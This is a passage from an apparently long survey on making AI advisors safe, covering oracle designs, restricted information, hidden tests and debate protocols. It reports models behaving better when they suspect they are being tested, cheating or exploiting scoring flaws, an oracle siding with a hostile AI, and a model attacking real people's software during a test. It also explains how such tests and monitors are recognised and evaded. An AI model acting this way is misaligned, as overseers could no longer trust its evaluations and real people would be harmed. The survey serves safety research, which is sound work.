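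### Reporting a range instead of choosing

An honest oracle may still have to choose between several forecasts that would all come true. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that figure correct, though 80% is unstable because a slightly higher or lower forecast would move the startup's actual chance of success further from 80%. The oracle's choice among these figures influences whether her company succeeds, but her question gives it no basis for choosing.

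Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, using a rule that leaves it no choice about which set. A reader who hears "10% to 40%" might settle on 15%, or on "20% to 30%", and act on that. The reported set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result from such readings. Many sets may meet this condition, so the oracle reports the smallest. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest one exists. If the answer doesn't affect the outcome, the set contains a single probability.

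When the answer has to be an interval, the oracle can often calculate it easily. Suppose the startup has a 40% chance of success if the oracle gives no answer. Under Heitzig's formula for the founder's reaction, announcing 40% would lower the chance to 31%, announcing 31% would lower it to 23%, and repeating this step would eventually bring it down to 10%. The oracle would therefore report "10% to 40%". This method works if a higher forecast never reduces the chance of success, and if announcing a range never leads to a chance of success that no single value in the range would lead to.

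That answer leaves out the two optimistic figures, which the founder might badly want to know. Heitzig also describes a version that includes every self-fulfilling figure, but in this example it gives "10% to 90%", which tells her very little. Someone has to decide in advance which version to use.

The proposal could fit into the Scientist AI's scaffold, with the Predictor estimating how readers would react and a fixed procedure finding the set. This procedure would replace rules such as choosing the least harmful forecast. It leaves less room for hidden preferences, but it also treats a disaster and its absence alike, so it gives up a chance to avoid harm. It would also depend on estimates of how people would respond to many possible announcements, and only the estimate for the announcement the oracle actually makes can be checked against an outcome.

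## How much protection comes from limiting what an advisor sees or says?

A counterfactual oracle can be allowed to write anything, because it gains nothing from how readers react. A developer who can't be sure of removing that incentive can instead restrict what the advisor says or what it knows, including whether a question is real.

### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design is the low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose its answer from a list that people wrote in advance. Suppose a hospital is choosing a treatment for a patient with chronic pain. Its pharmacists list 50 combinations of drug and dose that they consider safe to try, and the oracle picks one. The hospital gives the treatment, measures the patient's relief after three months, and uses a rule it fixed beforehand to calculate the oracle's reward. That ends the episode, during which nobody asks the oracle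 anything else.

The list prevents the oracle from giving arguments, promises or instructions, while the reward gives it a reason to choose well. The ban on further questions matters because an oracle that looked ahead could give a series of individually harmless answers that were dangerous in combination. For the same reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke require the oracle to pursue only the reward for its current answer.

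The protection from a short list is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the chance that a given answer would cause some serious harm if people received it, and let *N* be the number of answers on the list. The chance that at least one of them is harmful can't exceed the sum of the separate chances:

P(at least one harmful answer) ≤ *p* + *p* + … + *p* = *Np*

Even if a hostile oracle can identify the harmful answers, it can succeed only if the list contains one, so its chance of success is also at most *Np*. This bound holds even if the dangers are linked, for instance because the pharmacists overlooked one interaction that affects ten of the combinations.

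If an oracle chooses from 1,000 answers and each has a one-in-a-million chance (*p*) of being harmful, a hostile oracle has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a harmful one. An oracle that picked at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of doing harm. Hostility can therefore multiply the risk by up to a thousand, but the risk stays small because the list is short.

Free text makes the bound useless. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^20 five-word strings. Most are nonsense, but even if only one in ten billion made sense, 10 billion possible replies would remain, and *Np* would be 10,000. Since a probability can't be more than 1, a bound that high rules nothing out.

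A long run of yes/no questions has the same effect. Ten answers can form 1,024 different sequences, about as many as the list of a thousand. Twenty can form 1,048,576, and if each sequence has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, the bound is above 1. Using several oracles doesn't help by itself. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, people trust only messages of up to 5 bits, which allow 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half, but the two might collude, and the combined answer could be one that nobody had checked.

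Checking and rewarding each answer before asking the next question is safer. If the oracle pursues only the present reward, it can't plan across the sequence, so the risks of the individual answers add rather than multiply. Twenty yes/no questions then carry a risk of at most 20 × 2 × *p*, or 1 in 25,000. But the hospital would have to wait three months between questions, and as the discussion of myopia showed, a developer can't easily confirm that an oracle ignores the future.

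### What the bound leaves out

Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance by reading through a list, so the figure has to come from an argument about what harm a message like "drug 12, 20 milligrams" could do. That argument is convincing if the harm is persuading the staff to release the oracle, but much weaker if the harm is ordinary bad advice. If the question is whether the patient should take the drug, one of the two answers is probably wrong, and a hostile oracle can give it. Limiting the oracle to low-bandwidth answers therefore protects people from clever messages much better than from bad choices, and the patient depends on the pharmacists who wrote the list for protection from bad choices.

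The list also has to include everything readers can observe. A commenter on Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), a post that offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to ask an oracle, wondered how hackers would widen a restricted stream of bits. For example, if the oracle could delay its reply by any whole number of seconds from 1 to 60, a list of 1,000 answers would become 60,000 distinguishable messages, and the bound would rise from 0.1% to 6%.

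Another commenter pointed out that the reward could lead the oracle to help a hostile AI. Suppose such an AI is about to take power and would then give the oracle the highest possible reward. If one of the listed actions would stop that AI, the oracle would recommend a different one. This could happen even if no answer on the list is dangerous by itself, because the oracle only has to avoid the helpful one.

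### Questions that suit a short list

A low-bandwidth oracle can still make its own predictions come true, because people read its answers and act on them. The best questions have answers that don't change when the oracle announces them, such as which of 50 compounds binds most strongly to a protein. Armstrong and O'Rourke also accept questions where announcing the answer changes the outcome but not which answer is best.

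A share tip fails that test. Suppose an oracle is rewarded according to how well the share it names performs over a week. Without a tip, a large company's share would rise by 5% and a small company's by 3%. If a tip would add 1 percentage point to the large company's rise but 10 to the small company's, the oracle gets a higher reward for naming the small company, because its share would rise by 13%, compared with 6% for the large company's. The tip made the small company's share the better performer, and investors who wanted a forecast have paid for a price jump that may not last.

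Some answers can't be checked until people act on them. If a foundation funds only the research project an oracle recommends, it can't tell whether another project would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project picked at random, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The judgement can be entirely subjective, so the foundation doesn't need to define success in advance. In *Contest*, Armstrong imagines using the method to choose among a million projects. With that many options, the selection bound would be useless at a *p* of one in a million, though it may be hard for the oracle to do much harm by naming an existing project.

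Rewarding an oracle on a subjective judgement also has the same problem as training on approval. If the reward depends on the foundation's impression after a year, the oracle has an incentive to pick the project that will look best by then. The oracle can only choose from the short list, so it can't write the progress reports itself, which limits how it can exploit this.

### Limiting what the advisor knows

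An advisor can also do less damage if it can't tell people apart. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider a hospital that doesn't know whether its AI shares its goals. The hospital has reliable records of how many patients in a broad group need a treatment. It can also give the AI another attribute of each patient, such as a heartbeat pattern, but it doesn't know how that attribute relates to the need for treatment. The AI then reports how common the need is among patients with and without the attribute. The hospital treats patients whose reported chance of needing treatment is at least one half.

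Treating a patient who needs it earns 1 point, treating one who doesn't loses 1 point, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. The AI is either fully aligned with the hospital or completely opposed to it. An opposed AI can lie, but its report has to agree with the records, because otherwise the hospital would catch the lie.

Suppose 40 in 100 patients need treatment. Treating everyone would score (40 − 60)/100 = −0.2, so without advice the hospital treats nobody and scores 0. Suppose the hospital then gives the AI an attribute that 40 patients have and 60 don't. In the best case, those 40 are exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this, and the hospital scores +0.4.

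In the worst case, the attribute is just as informative, but the AI falsely reports that none of the 40 need treatment and that two-thirds of the other 60 do. Two-thirds of 60 is 40, so the report fits the records. The hospital treats 60 people who don't need it, leaves out everyone who does, and scores −0.6.

The hospital can reduce this risk by choosing an attribute that marks out a smaller group.

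| Share of patients the attribute marks out | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Just under 20% | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 25% | +0.25 | −0.45 |
| 40% | +0.40 | −0.60 |

A small group limits the harm because the AI can't get the hospital to treat everyone else. If the attribute marks out 10 patients, the AI would have to claim that at least 45 of the other 90 need treatment, and the hospital knows that only 40 patients in total do. The most it can do is send the wrong 10 people for treatment. A small group also limits the benefit, since an honest AI can identify only 10 of the 40 patients who need help.

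The protection fails abruptly at 20%. Once the remaining group has 80 members or fewer, the AI can claim that half of them need treatment without contradicting the records, so it can choose which of the two groups the hospital treats. At that point the possible harm doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, while the possible benefit barely changes. A hospital that chose a 25% group to be moderately cautious would take on much more risk than it might expect.

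### How much trust justifies how much information

The choice depends on how likely the hospital thinks it is that the AI is hostile. Call this chance *α*, and suppose for simplicity that the AI's type decides between the best and the worst case. The expected scores are then

full information: 0.4(1 − *α*) − 0.6*α* = 0.4 − *α*

small group (just under 20%): 0.2(1 − *α*) − 0.2*α* = 0.2 − 0.4*α*

no information: 0

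| Chance that the AI is hostile | Full information | Small group | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.20 | −0.04 | 0 |

Full information is best if the chance of hostility is below one-third, and the small group is best between one-third and one-half. Above one-half, the hospital should ignore the AI.

These thresholds are surprisingly generous to the AI, partly because the best case assumes that the attribute is perfectly informative. If the attribute were unrelated to the need for treatment, an honest AI would add nothing, but a hostile one could still claim that two-thirds of the 60 need treatment. The hospital would lose 0.12 by treating them. A hospital that doubts the extra data are useful should therefore be more reluctant to share them than the table suggests.

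Most hospitals would have records for several groups of patients, and caution sacrifices more of the benefit of an honest AI in some groups than in others. Fudenberg and Liang give an example in which 65% of one group and 52% of another need treatment. By their formula, the hospital should switch to a small subgroup once the chance of hostility passes 12.5% for the first group and about 48% for the second. The thresholds differ because a safe subgroup can contain up to 30% of the first group but only 4% of the second, which leaves very few patients for an honest AI to help. If fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of a group need treatment, the records constrain the AI so well that sharing only some of them is never better than both sharing everything and sharing nothing. The hospital should then share everything if hostility is less likely than not, and otherwise share nothing.

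The hospital can do better if it knows something about the attribute. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and the AI is as likely to be hostile as not, so that consulting it is worth nothing on average. Suppose also that the hospital can find an attribute that may prove a patient needs treatment but can't lower anyone's chance of needing it below 16%. Even a hostile AI then sends some of the right people for treatment, because at least 16% of any group it picks will need it. The hospital's best choice is to let the AI pick about 16% of patients, which gives an expected score of roughly 0.03. With attributes like this, some use of the AI remains worthwhile until the chance of hostility reaches 71%. But the hospital has to know the 16% limit from its own medical evidence, since a hostile AI has reason to supply a false one.

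The model covers a single decision by an AI whose goals either fully match the user's or fully oppose them. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment and repeated use to later work. The sponsored health app's goals would match the patient's on avoiding liver failure and differ slightly on the dose, so the worst case in the table greatly overstates the harm it would do. The method also requires someone to control what data the advisor sees. A patient who chats freely with it will mention their job, their fears and their last three prescriptions, and may quickly reveal everything the hospital withheld.

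### Tests the advisor can't recognise

A hospital that could find out whether its AI was hostile wouldn't need to guess *α*. It could test the AI on invented patients before using it on real ones, but a hostile advisor that recognises the test will give sound advice until it passes. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses what happens if the advisor can't tell a test from the real case. For that, the cases have to look alike, and the advisor must not remember how many it has already seen. A developer can easily prevent it from remembering by starting a fresh copy for every question.

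In their model, a misaligned advisor gets *R* if it gives bad advice in the real case and loses 1 if it gives good advice there. It gets nothing if it fails the tests and the hospital never uses it. Since every case looks the same, it has to give good advice with the same probability *γ* each time. If the hospital uses the advisor only after it gives good advice in all *N* tests, its expected gain is

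*γ*^*N* × [(1 − *γ*)*R* − *γ*]

The first factor is the chance of passing, and the bracket is what the advisor gets from the real case. Behaving better raises the first and lowers the second. The best compromise is

*γ* = *NR* / ((*N* + 1)(*R* + 1))

For *R* = 1, this gives the following results.

| Hidden tests | Chance of good advice in each case | Chance that a misaligned advisor passes them all |
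|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 33% | 11% |
| 5 | 42% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.04% |

An aligned advisor always passes the tests. If the misaligned advisor could recognise them, it would always pass too, and then give bad advice in the real case.

Chen and colleagues call this the screening effect. There is also a disciplining effect, because an advisor that can't identify the real case will sometimes behave well in it by mistake. An advisor with more to gain from being used risks bad advice less often. At *R* = 9 with ten tests, it would give good advice 82% of the time and pass every test 13% of the time. A hospital might be glad to use such an advisor even knowing it was misaligned. Screening works without any advance commitment, but to get the most out of the disciplining effect, the hospital has to commit to its rule for using the advisor before the tests begin.

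The hospital could also keep the number of tests secret and leave the advisor's memory alone. This works only if the hospital commits in advance to sometimes using the advisor without any tests, which it would refuse to do if it were free to change its mind.

### How much a leak matters

All of this assumes that the agent can't distinguish the real world from a simulation, as *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) points out. Real tests will contain some clues that they are simulated, but Chen and colleagues prove that partial clues don't ruin the method if the hospital commits to its rule and runs enough tests.

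More testing can expose an advisor that uses a clue to tell real cases from tests, but only if the clue sometimes appears in tests. Suppose an advisor gives bad advice whenever it sees a detail that appears in most real cases and in 1% of tests. It would have a 99.3% chance of failing at least one of 500 tests. If the detail never appeared in tests, the same advisor would pass any number of them. The hospital therefore has to remove every reliable sign that a case is real, because the advisor needs to find only one.

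High stakes probably help an advisor tell real questions from tests. The enemy in Sobel's model tells the truth until it gets a valuable question, so the tests have to include questions that look just as valuable. Testers can easily invent a patient with a headache, but they would find it hard to write a convincing request for advice from a finance minister during a bank run.

### What recent models notice

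Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, and some act on that suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which investigators examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43% of the transcripts, they linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic didn't report whether those choices made the model look better or worse, so we can't tell from the audit how much this awareness matters.

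An experiment on the related model Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that a model's beliefs about being tested can matter a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that the model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when one added line stated that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also looked unusually honest on peralice's wider set of temptations, cheating in about 10% of runs against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, but it exploited accidental flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. These results come from a couple of days' work and peralice calls them very tentative. Telling a model about a test also isn't the same as letting it guess. Still, in Chen and colleagues'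 model, a test is worthless if an AI behaves better when it believes it is being tested.

An AI's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't always change its behaviour. *Trilemma* (2026) tested AI agents working for fictional employees whose interests in honesty and confidentiality clashed. In 90 cases an agent suspected an evaluation, and in about two-thirds of those it treated the people or the data as made up. The researchers compared deception by two employees' agents and found that suspicion changed neither whether those agents deceived nor how. A high rate of suspicion is therefore a reason to question a test's result, but only comparing behaviour with and without suspicion can show whether the result is still valid.

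The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind that post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. This matters for hidden tests because the simplest way to learn whether a model has detected a test is to read its reasoning. If the reasoning becomes less informative, a hospital may not know that its tests have stopped working.

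Testers can respond with more realistic tests. AISI built a test that imitates a coding agent working inside an AI company, and models considered the possibility that they were being tested substantially less often than in the standard version of the same software. Tests of advisors should be easier to disguise than tests of agents, since a patient's question is a few lines of text with no simulated computer around it. A hospital could reuse real questions from its own records. It could even decide at random, after the advisor has answered, whether anyone will see the answer, as with a counterfactual oracle. The question would then be real either way, so it would contain no clue that the advisor was being tested.

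Making an advisor unsure what is real also carries a risk. In Chen and colleagues' model, an aligned advisor gives good advice despite this uncertainty, but present models aren't that reliable. During a security test by AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked when it would say, if asked directly, that real people would be harmed, so the mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation. Still, teaching an advisor that any patient may be fictional risks making it careless with real patients.

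### What the limits cost

Each limit removes something that makes an advisor useful. *Contest* concedes that people can no longer ask a low-bandwidth oracle any question they like or talk with it at length to clarify what they mean. The patient who hears "drug 12, 20 milligrams" can't ask about the liver or mention a planned pregnancy. The answer leaves out any argument that could mislead them, along with any reasons their doctor could check. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, the safe subgroup gives up half of what an honest AI could have achieved.

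Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how narrow the task is. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) weigh an AI's misalignment against its accuracy and the range of actions available to it. They find that an AI must be nearly perfectly aligned to be trusted with every kind of problem. This finding favours giving a restricted advisor one well-defined job, such as ranking 50 treatments, over restricting a general assistant until it is safe for everything.

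Given the choice, patients will probably not choose the restricted version, because an oracle limited to 50 answers can't offer the easy conversation that people liked in Ibrahim and colleagues' flattering chatbot. A patient who dislikes the hospital's oracle can also ask ChatGPT the same question at home and include all the details the hospital withheld, in which case the limits protect the hospital's decision but not the patient's.

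Institutions have more reason to accept these limits. Fudenberg and Liang note that doctors now recommend cardiac ablation, a treatment for irregular heartbeat, based on the patient's age, how often the irregular rhythm occurs, and a few other summary figures. An AI limited to one more attribute would fit into that routine without taking away anything doctors already have. Hidden tests require even less of users, who never see them. The developer bears the main burden, having to keep inventing cases that the next model won't recognise.

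## When should debate between two advisors bring out the truth?

Limiting what an advisor sees or says loses some of the information it could provide. A hospital could instead let the advisor speak freely and bring in a rival that gains by exposing whatever the first one leaves out or gets wrong.

### Rivals who can prove what they say

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, the economists Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They assumed that the user can verify whatever the parties report. A sophisticated user who knows the subject and the parties' interests may not need competition, because they can infer that anything a party withholds is unfavourable to it. A user without that knowledge does need competition. Competition alone isn't generally enough, but it can make up for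 the user's lack of knowledge and scepticism if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica explain that all the facts come out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants the user to know it.

In the earlier example of the pain treatment, five of the ten trials succeeded and five failed. Suppose a second advisor works for the maker of a competing treatment. The first advisor reports all five successes and the second reports all five failures. A patient who takes these ten results at face value will correctly put the chance that the treatment is good at 34%.

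This fails if the advisors have limited space. If each can describe only three trials, the patient sees three successes and three failures and would naively estimate 40%. But the patient would see the same thing if seven trials had succeeded and three had failed, in which case the correct figure is 86%. It also fails if the rivals share an interest. Two drug companies will expose the flaws in each other's trials, but neither gains by mentioning that exercise works just as well.

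### Opposite biases when nobody can check

Rival advisors can help even under cheap talk, where the user can't verify anything they say. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) adds a second advisor to Crawford and Sobel's model. Both advisors know the right decision, they speak in turn, and each knows the other is also advising.

If both advisors want to push the decision in the same direction, the user does best by consulting only the less biased one. In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, the biases are equivalent to 2.5 and 11 milligrams on the patient's 100-milligram scale. The user's expected loss is 0.0083 with the less biased advisor alone and 0.0247 in the best equilibrium that uses both. An advisor can exaggerate slightly because it expects the other to go along. If neither knew about the other, combining their reports would reduce the loss to 0.0081. Two chatbots that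 both learned from users' approval probably have similar biases, so a patient may gain little by asking a second.

Debate works much better when the advisors have opposite biases. Suppose the patient's insurer runs one advisor, which wants low doses. The other is the sponsored app, which wants 12 milligrams more than the right dose, so if the right dose is 20 milligrams, the app wants 32. The insurer's advisor names a dose first, and the patient takes it unless the app then names one at least 24 milligrams higher. In that case, the patient takes the app's dose.

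| Insurer's advisor names | App's best reply | Patient takes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (the truth) | Agree | 20 |
| 15 | Name 39 | 39 |
| 5 | Name 32 | 32 |

When the insurer's advisor tells the truth, the app can get a dose of either 20 milligrams or at least 44. Both 20 and 44 are 12 milligrams from the dose it wants, so it gains nothing by objecting. When the insurer's advisor names a lower dose, the app gains by objecting, and the patient gets more of the drug than if the advisor had told the truth. The insurer's advisor therefore tells the truth, however low a dose it wants.

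The method reveals the right dose exactly up to 76 milligrams. Above that, the app would have to name a dose higher than the scale allows, so the patient learns only that the right dose is between 76 and 100. The expected loss is about 0.001, compared with 0.035 when the patient consults only the app. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), shows that a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can reveal everything.

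However, the patient has to know the app's bias to set the 24-milligram threshold. The patient's trust in an objection is also slightly artificial, because the app never objects in equilibrium, so the patient can't learn from experience whether an objection would deserve that trust. And two extremist advisors, each of which always prefers its own end of the scale to the right dose, reveal nothing.

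### A friendly advisor and a hostile one

In *Advisor games*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano used a contest between two AI advisors to define what it would mean for people to understand an AI's decisions. In a medical version of the game, each advisor proposes a diagnosis to a human judge. The friendly advisor wants the judge to choose well and the adversarial one wants the judge to choose badly, but the judge doesn't know which is which. The advisors can cite past cases or point out problems with each other's diagnoses. To solve the game, researchers must find an algorithm for the friendly advisor and a procedure for the judge that together give good results against any adversary.

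Christiano found that a trivial strategy solves this problem. The judge and the friendly advisor agree in advance on some diagnostic algorithm, which the friendly advisor runs. If the two advisors disagree about its output, the judge has them divide the computation into smaller and smaller parts until their disagreement is about a single step. The judge checks that step and trusts the advisor who got it right.

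This proves which advisor ran the algorithm, but the judge learns nothing about whether the algorithm makes good diagnoses. The game was meant to avoid having to trust an algorithm. Christiano considered several changes to the rules, but none seemed very satisfactory. They included preventing advisors from recording enough of their training to prove how it went, and keeping the judge from knowing anything about the friendly advisor's algorithm.

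The game also needs an adversary with the same abilities as the friendly advisor. Otherwise, a research team that had built an unusually eloquent advisor could tell the judge to believe whoever was more eloquent, and this would appear to work until somebody built an equally eloquent adversary.

### How a debate works

In debate, as Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it, nobody has to play the villain. Two AI systems, here called Alice and Bob, compete under the same rules:

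1. Both see a question, and each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the debate and decides who gave the most useful true information.
4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, which makes the game zero-sum.

Developers train the systems on these rewards, and one model can learn by playing both sides. After training, the model can answer a user's question without a debate.

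The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a debater who lies gives its opponent an easy win, so the best strategy is to tell the truth convincingly. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test in each setting.

In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no reply that could change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she loses because she has stopped defending Alaska.

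The debate follows one line of argument, which both sides chose because they expected to win on it, so it leaves out other things relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the weather. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur can't tell whether a professional's opening move is good but can count the score after two strong players have finished the game.

### Tracing a false total to one entry

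Debate can settle a large question by narrowing it to a small one. Suppose 1,024 patients took the drug and 11 suffered liver damage, but Alice says only 10 did. The judge can check one patient's record but doesn't have time to read all of the records.

Bob disputes the total, so Alice must say how many cases are in each half of the records, and her two figures must add up to her total of 10. The true figures are 6 and 5, so at least one of hers is false. Bob points to a half with a false figure, and Alice has to split that half the same way.

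| Splits so far | Records in dispute | Alice's figure | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,024 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 | 1 to 512 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 257 to 512 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 257 to 384 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 321 to 384 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 342 only | 0 | 1 |

After ten splits, the only question left is whether patient 342 had liver damage. The judge reads that record, finds that the patient did, and declares Bob the winner. The judge has done ten simple additions and read one record. With a million records, 20 splits would be enough. If Alice had given the true total, she could have given true figures at every split, and any record Bob led the judge to would have matched her figure.

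Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers, and they use complexity theory, a branch of computer science, to show which questions it could settle. A judge working alone can answer only questions they can solve. With one advisor, the judge can also answer questions whose solutions are easy to check, as a completed jigsaw puzzle is. With a long enough debate between perfect players, the judge can settle any question in a much larger class called PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would take an astronomical amount of time. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

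Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, because real debaters won't play perfectly and real judges aren't algorithms. The judge also needs something reliable to check at the end. If the hospital had lost patient 342's record, Alice and Bob could have kept arguing with nothing to settle the dispute.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob can find the false half because he can count the cases himself. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, partly on physics questions, and found that an honest debater often can't find the flaw.

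They first had to deal with simpler tricks. Some dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To stop this, the rules let an opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy doesn't know what was said later, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. Other dishonest debaters made only true claims that together gave a misleading impression, like the earlier advisor that mentioned only three successful trials. The rules therefore let the opponent argue directly about which answer is better, given everything both sides have said.

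Barnes and Christiano had no fix for the obfuscated argument, a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can locate. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number has prime factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater picks some value and claims that the number has no prime factor below it and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably identify a false one could also factor the number, which is extremely hard.

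A judge might learn to distrust that argument, but people could construct less obvious ones for all the physics questions in the study. The dishonest debater looks for a supporting claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They assert it, then do the same many more times. If their answer is wrong, some of these claims will almost certainly be false, but the debater doesn't know which ones and so can't reveal them.

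Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. If the judge checks 20 steps at random, there is a 98% chance that all 20 are correct. An honest argument of the same length would also pass this check. In both cases, one debater says the argument is sound, while the other says there must be a mistake but can't point to it. Asking how confident the debaters are doesn't help much, because an honest debater who is 99.9% sure of each of 1,000 independent steps should be only 37% sure that the whole argument is free of errors.

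This undermines the result about PSPACE, which assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters have limited power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters can verify step by step. Experts often can't verify what they know this way. For example, a doctor may be rightly confident in a diagnosis because of long experience, but unable to justify it in steps that a patient could check.

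### Writing out every step

One solution is to make the dishonest debater commit to every detail at the start. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed this in 2023 as doubly-efficient debate. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains the method.

Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and gives instructions for reviewing the published studies. Many steps need human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. Alice does the review and writes down every step, including her prediction of what a human expert would say about each study. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong. The human judges only that step, and that judgement decides the debate.

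The method needs the same number of human judgements however long the review is. The honest debater needs only slightly more computing power than the review itself, even if a dishonest opponent uses vastly more. Obfuscation fails because every step is simple enough for a person to judge, so Bob can go through the steps and find the error.

But a model may have learned things that it can't write out briefly in such steps. It might recognise a disease from patterns in millions of records, and a full justification could be about as long as its training data. The debaters could try to save work by expanding only the disputed parts of a shorter argument, but that allows obfuscated arguments again, because Alice can write a short argument with steps that neither debater can check.

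### Putting a probability on each step

Prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, lets Bob express doubt without having to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sets out its current form. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then selects a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. In each round, Alice gains if she correctly predicts whether Bob's new estimates will be higher or lower than his previous one. At the last level, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

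Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can say that the whole argument is certainly wrong and still give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is wrong, and her reward is proportional to his error. She will probably pick a true subclaim, where his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again at the next level, his error shrinks to about 1 point, so she gains little from a flaw that she can't find herself.

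The danger is that Bob could defeat a good argument by casting a little doubt on every part. The method therefore works only for stable arguments, in which small doubts about the parts cause only limited doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, an argument is *ρ*-stable when

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρε*

In one of the paper's examples, the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. With 300 studies, 200 are favourable, and 50 of those, or a quarter, would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so *ρ* is 4. A 1% doubt about each study then creates at most a 4% doubt about the conclusion. In a chain of 100 steps that must all be correct, *ρ* is 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

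The theorem has two parts. Completeness means that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she has a stable argument made of subclaims that she can solve. Soundness means that some Bob can hold a dishonest Alice's rewards down, on average over many questions, without using much more computing power than she does. If the argument has *d* levels and *v* = 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), the guarantees are

honest Alice's average payoff ≥ *v*

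any Alice's average payoff ≤ *v* × (share of questions she answers correctly) + *η*

where *η* is a small margin that Bob can reduce by doing more work. A developer can therefore use Alice's average payoff to judge whether training has succeeded.

Soundness doesn't require stability, so when an argument is unstable, the method is less useful but not less safe. It will reject some true conclusions, including those of many long mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. The main theorem in an earlier version of their paper was wrong because of how it defined stability, and they corrected it in the July 2026 revision.

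The method requires arguments with few subclaims at each level, because the bound on Bob's work grows at least eightfold with each additional subclaim in a round. The proof also constructs Bob by comparing his estimates with the true answers, which nobody would have for the questions that matter. It shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training would find him.

### How little the judge has to read

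Human judges have limited time, so it matters how much of a debate they must read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measured this in bits, or single yes-or-no symbols. They proved that for any question debate can efficiently settle, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

Suppose the answer depends on a computation with about a million simple logical steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the location of that step, which takes 20 bits, then Alice's result for it and its two inputs, which take 3 more. After reading these 23 bits of a million-bit transcript, the judge can tell whether Alice made a mistake. In general, the judge needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits for a computation with *s* steps.

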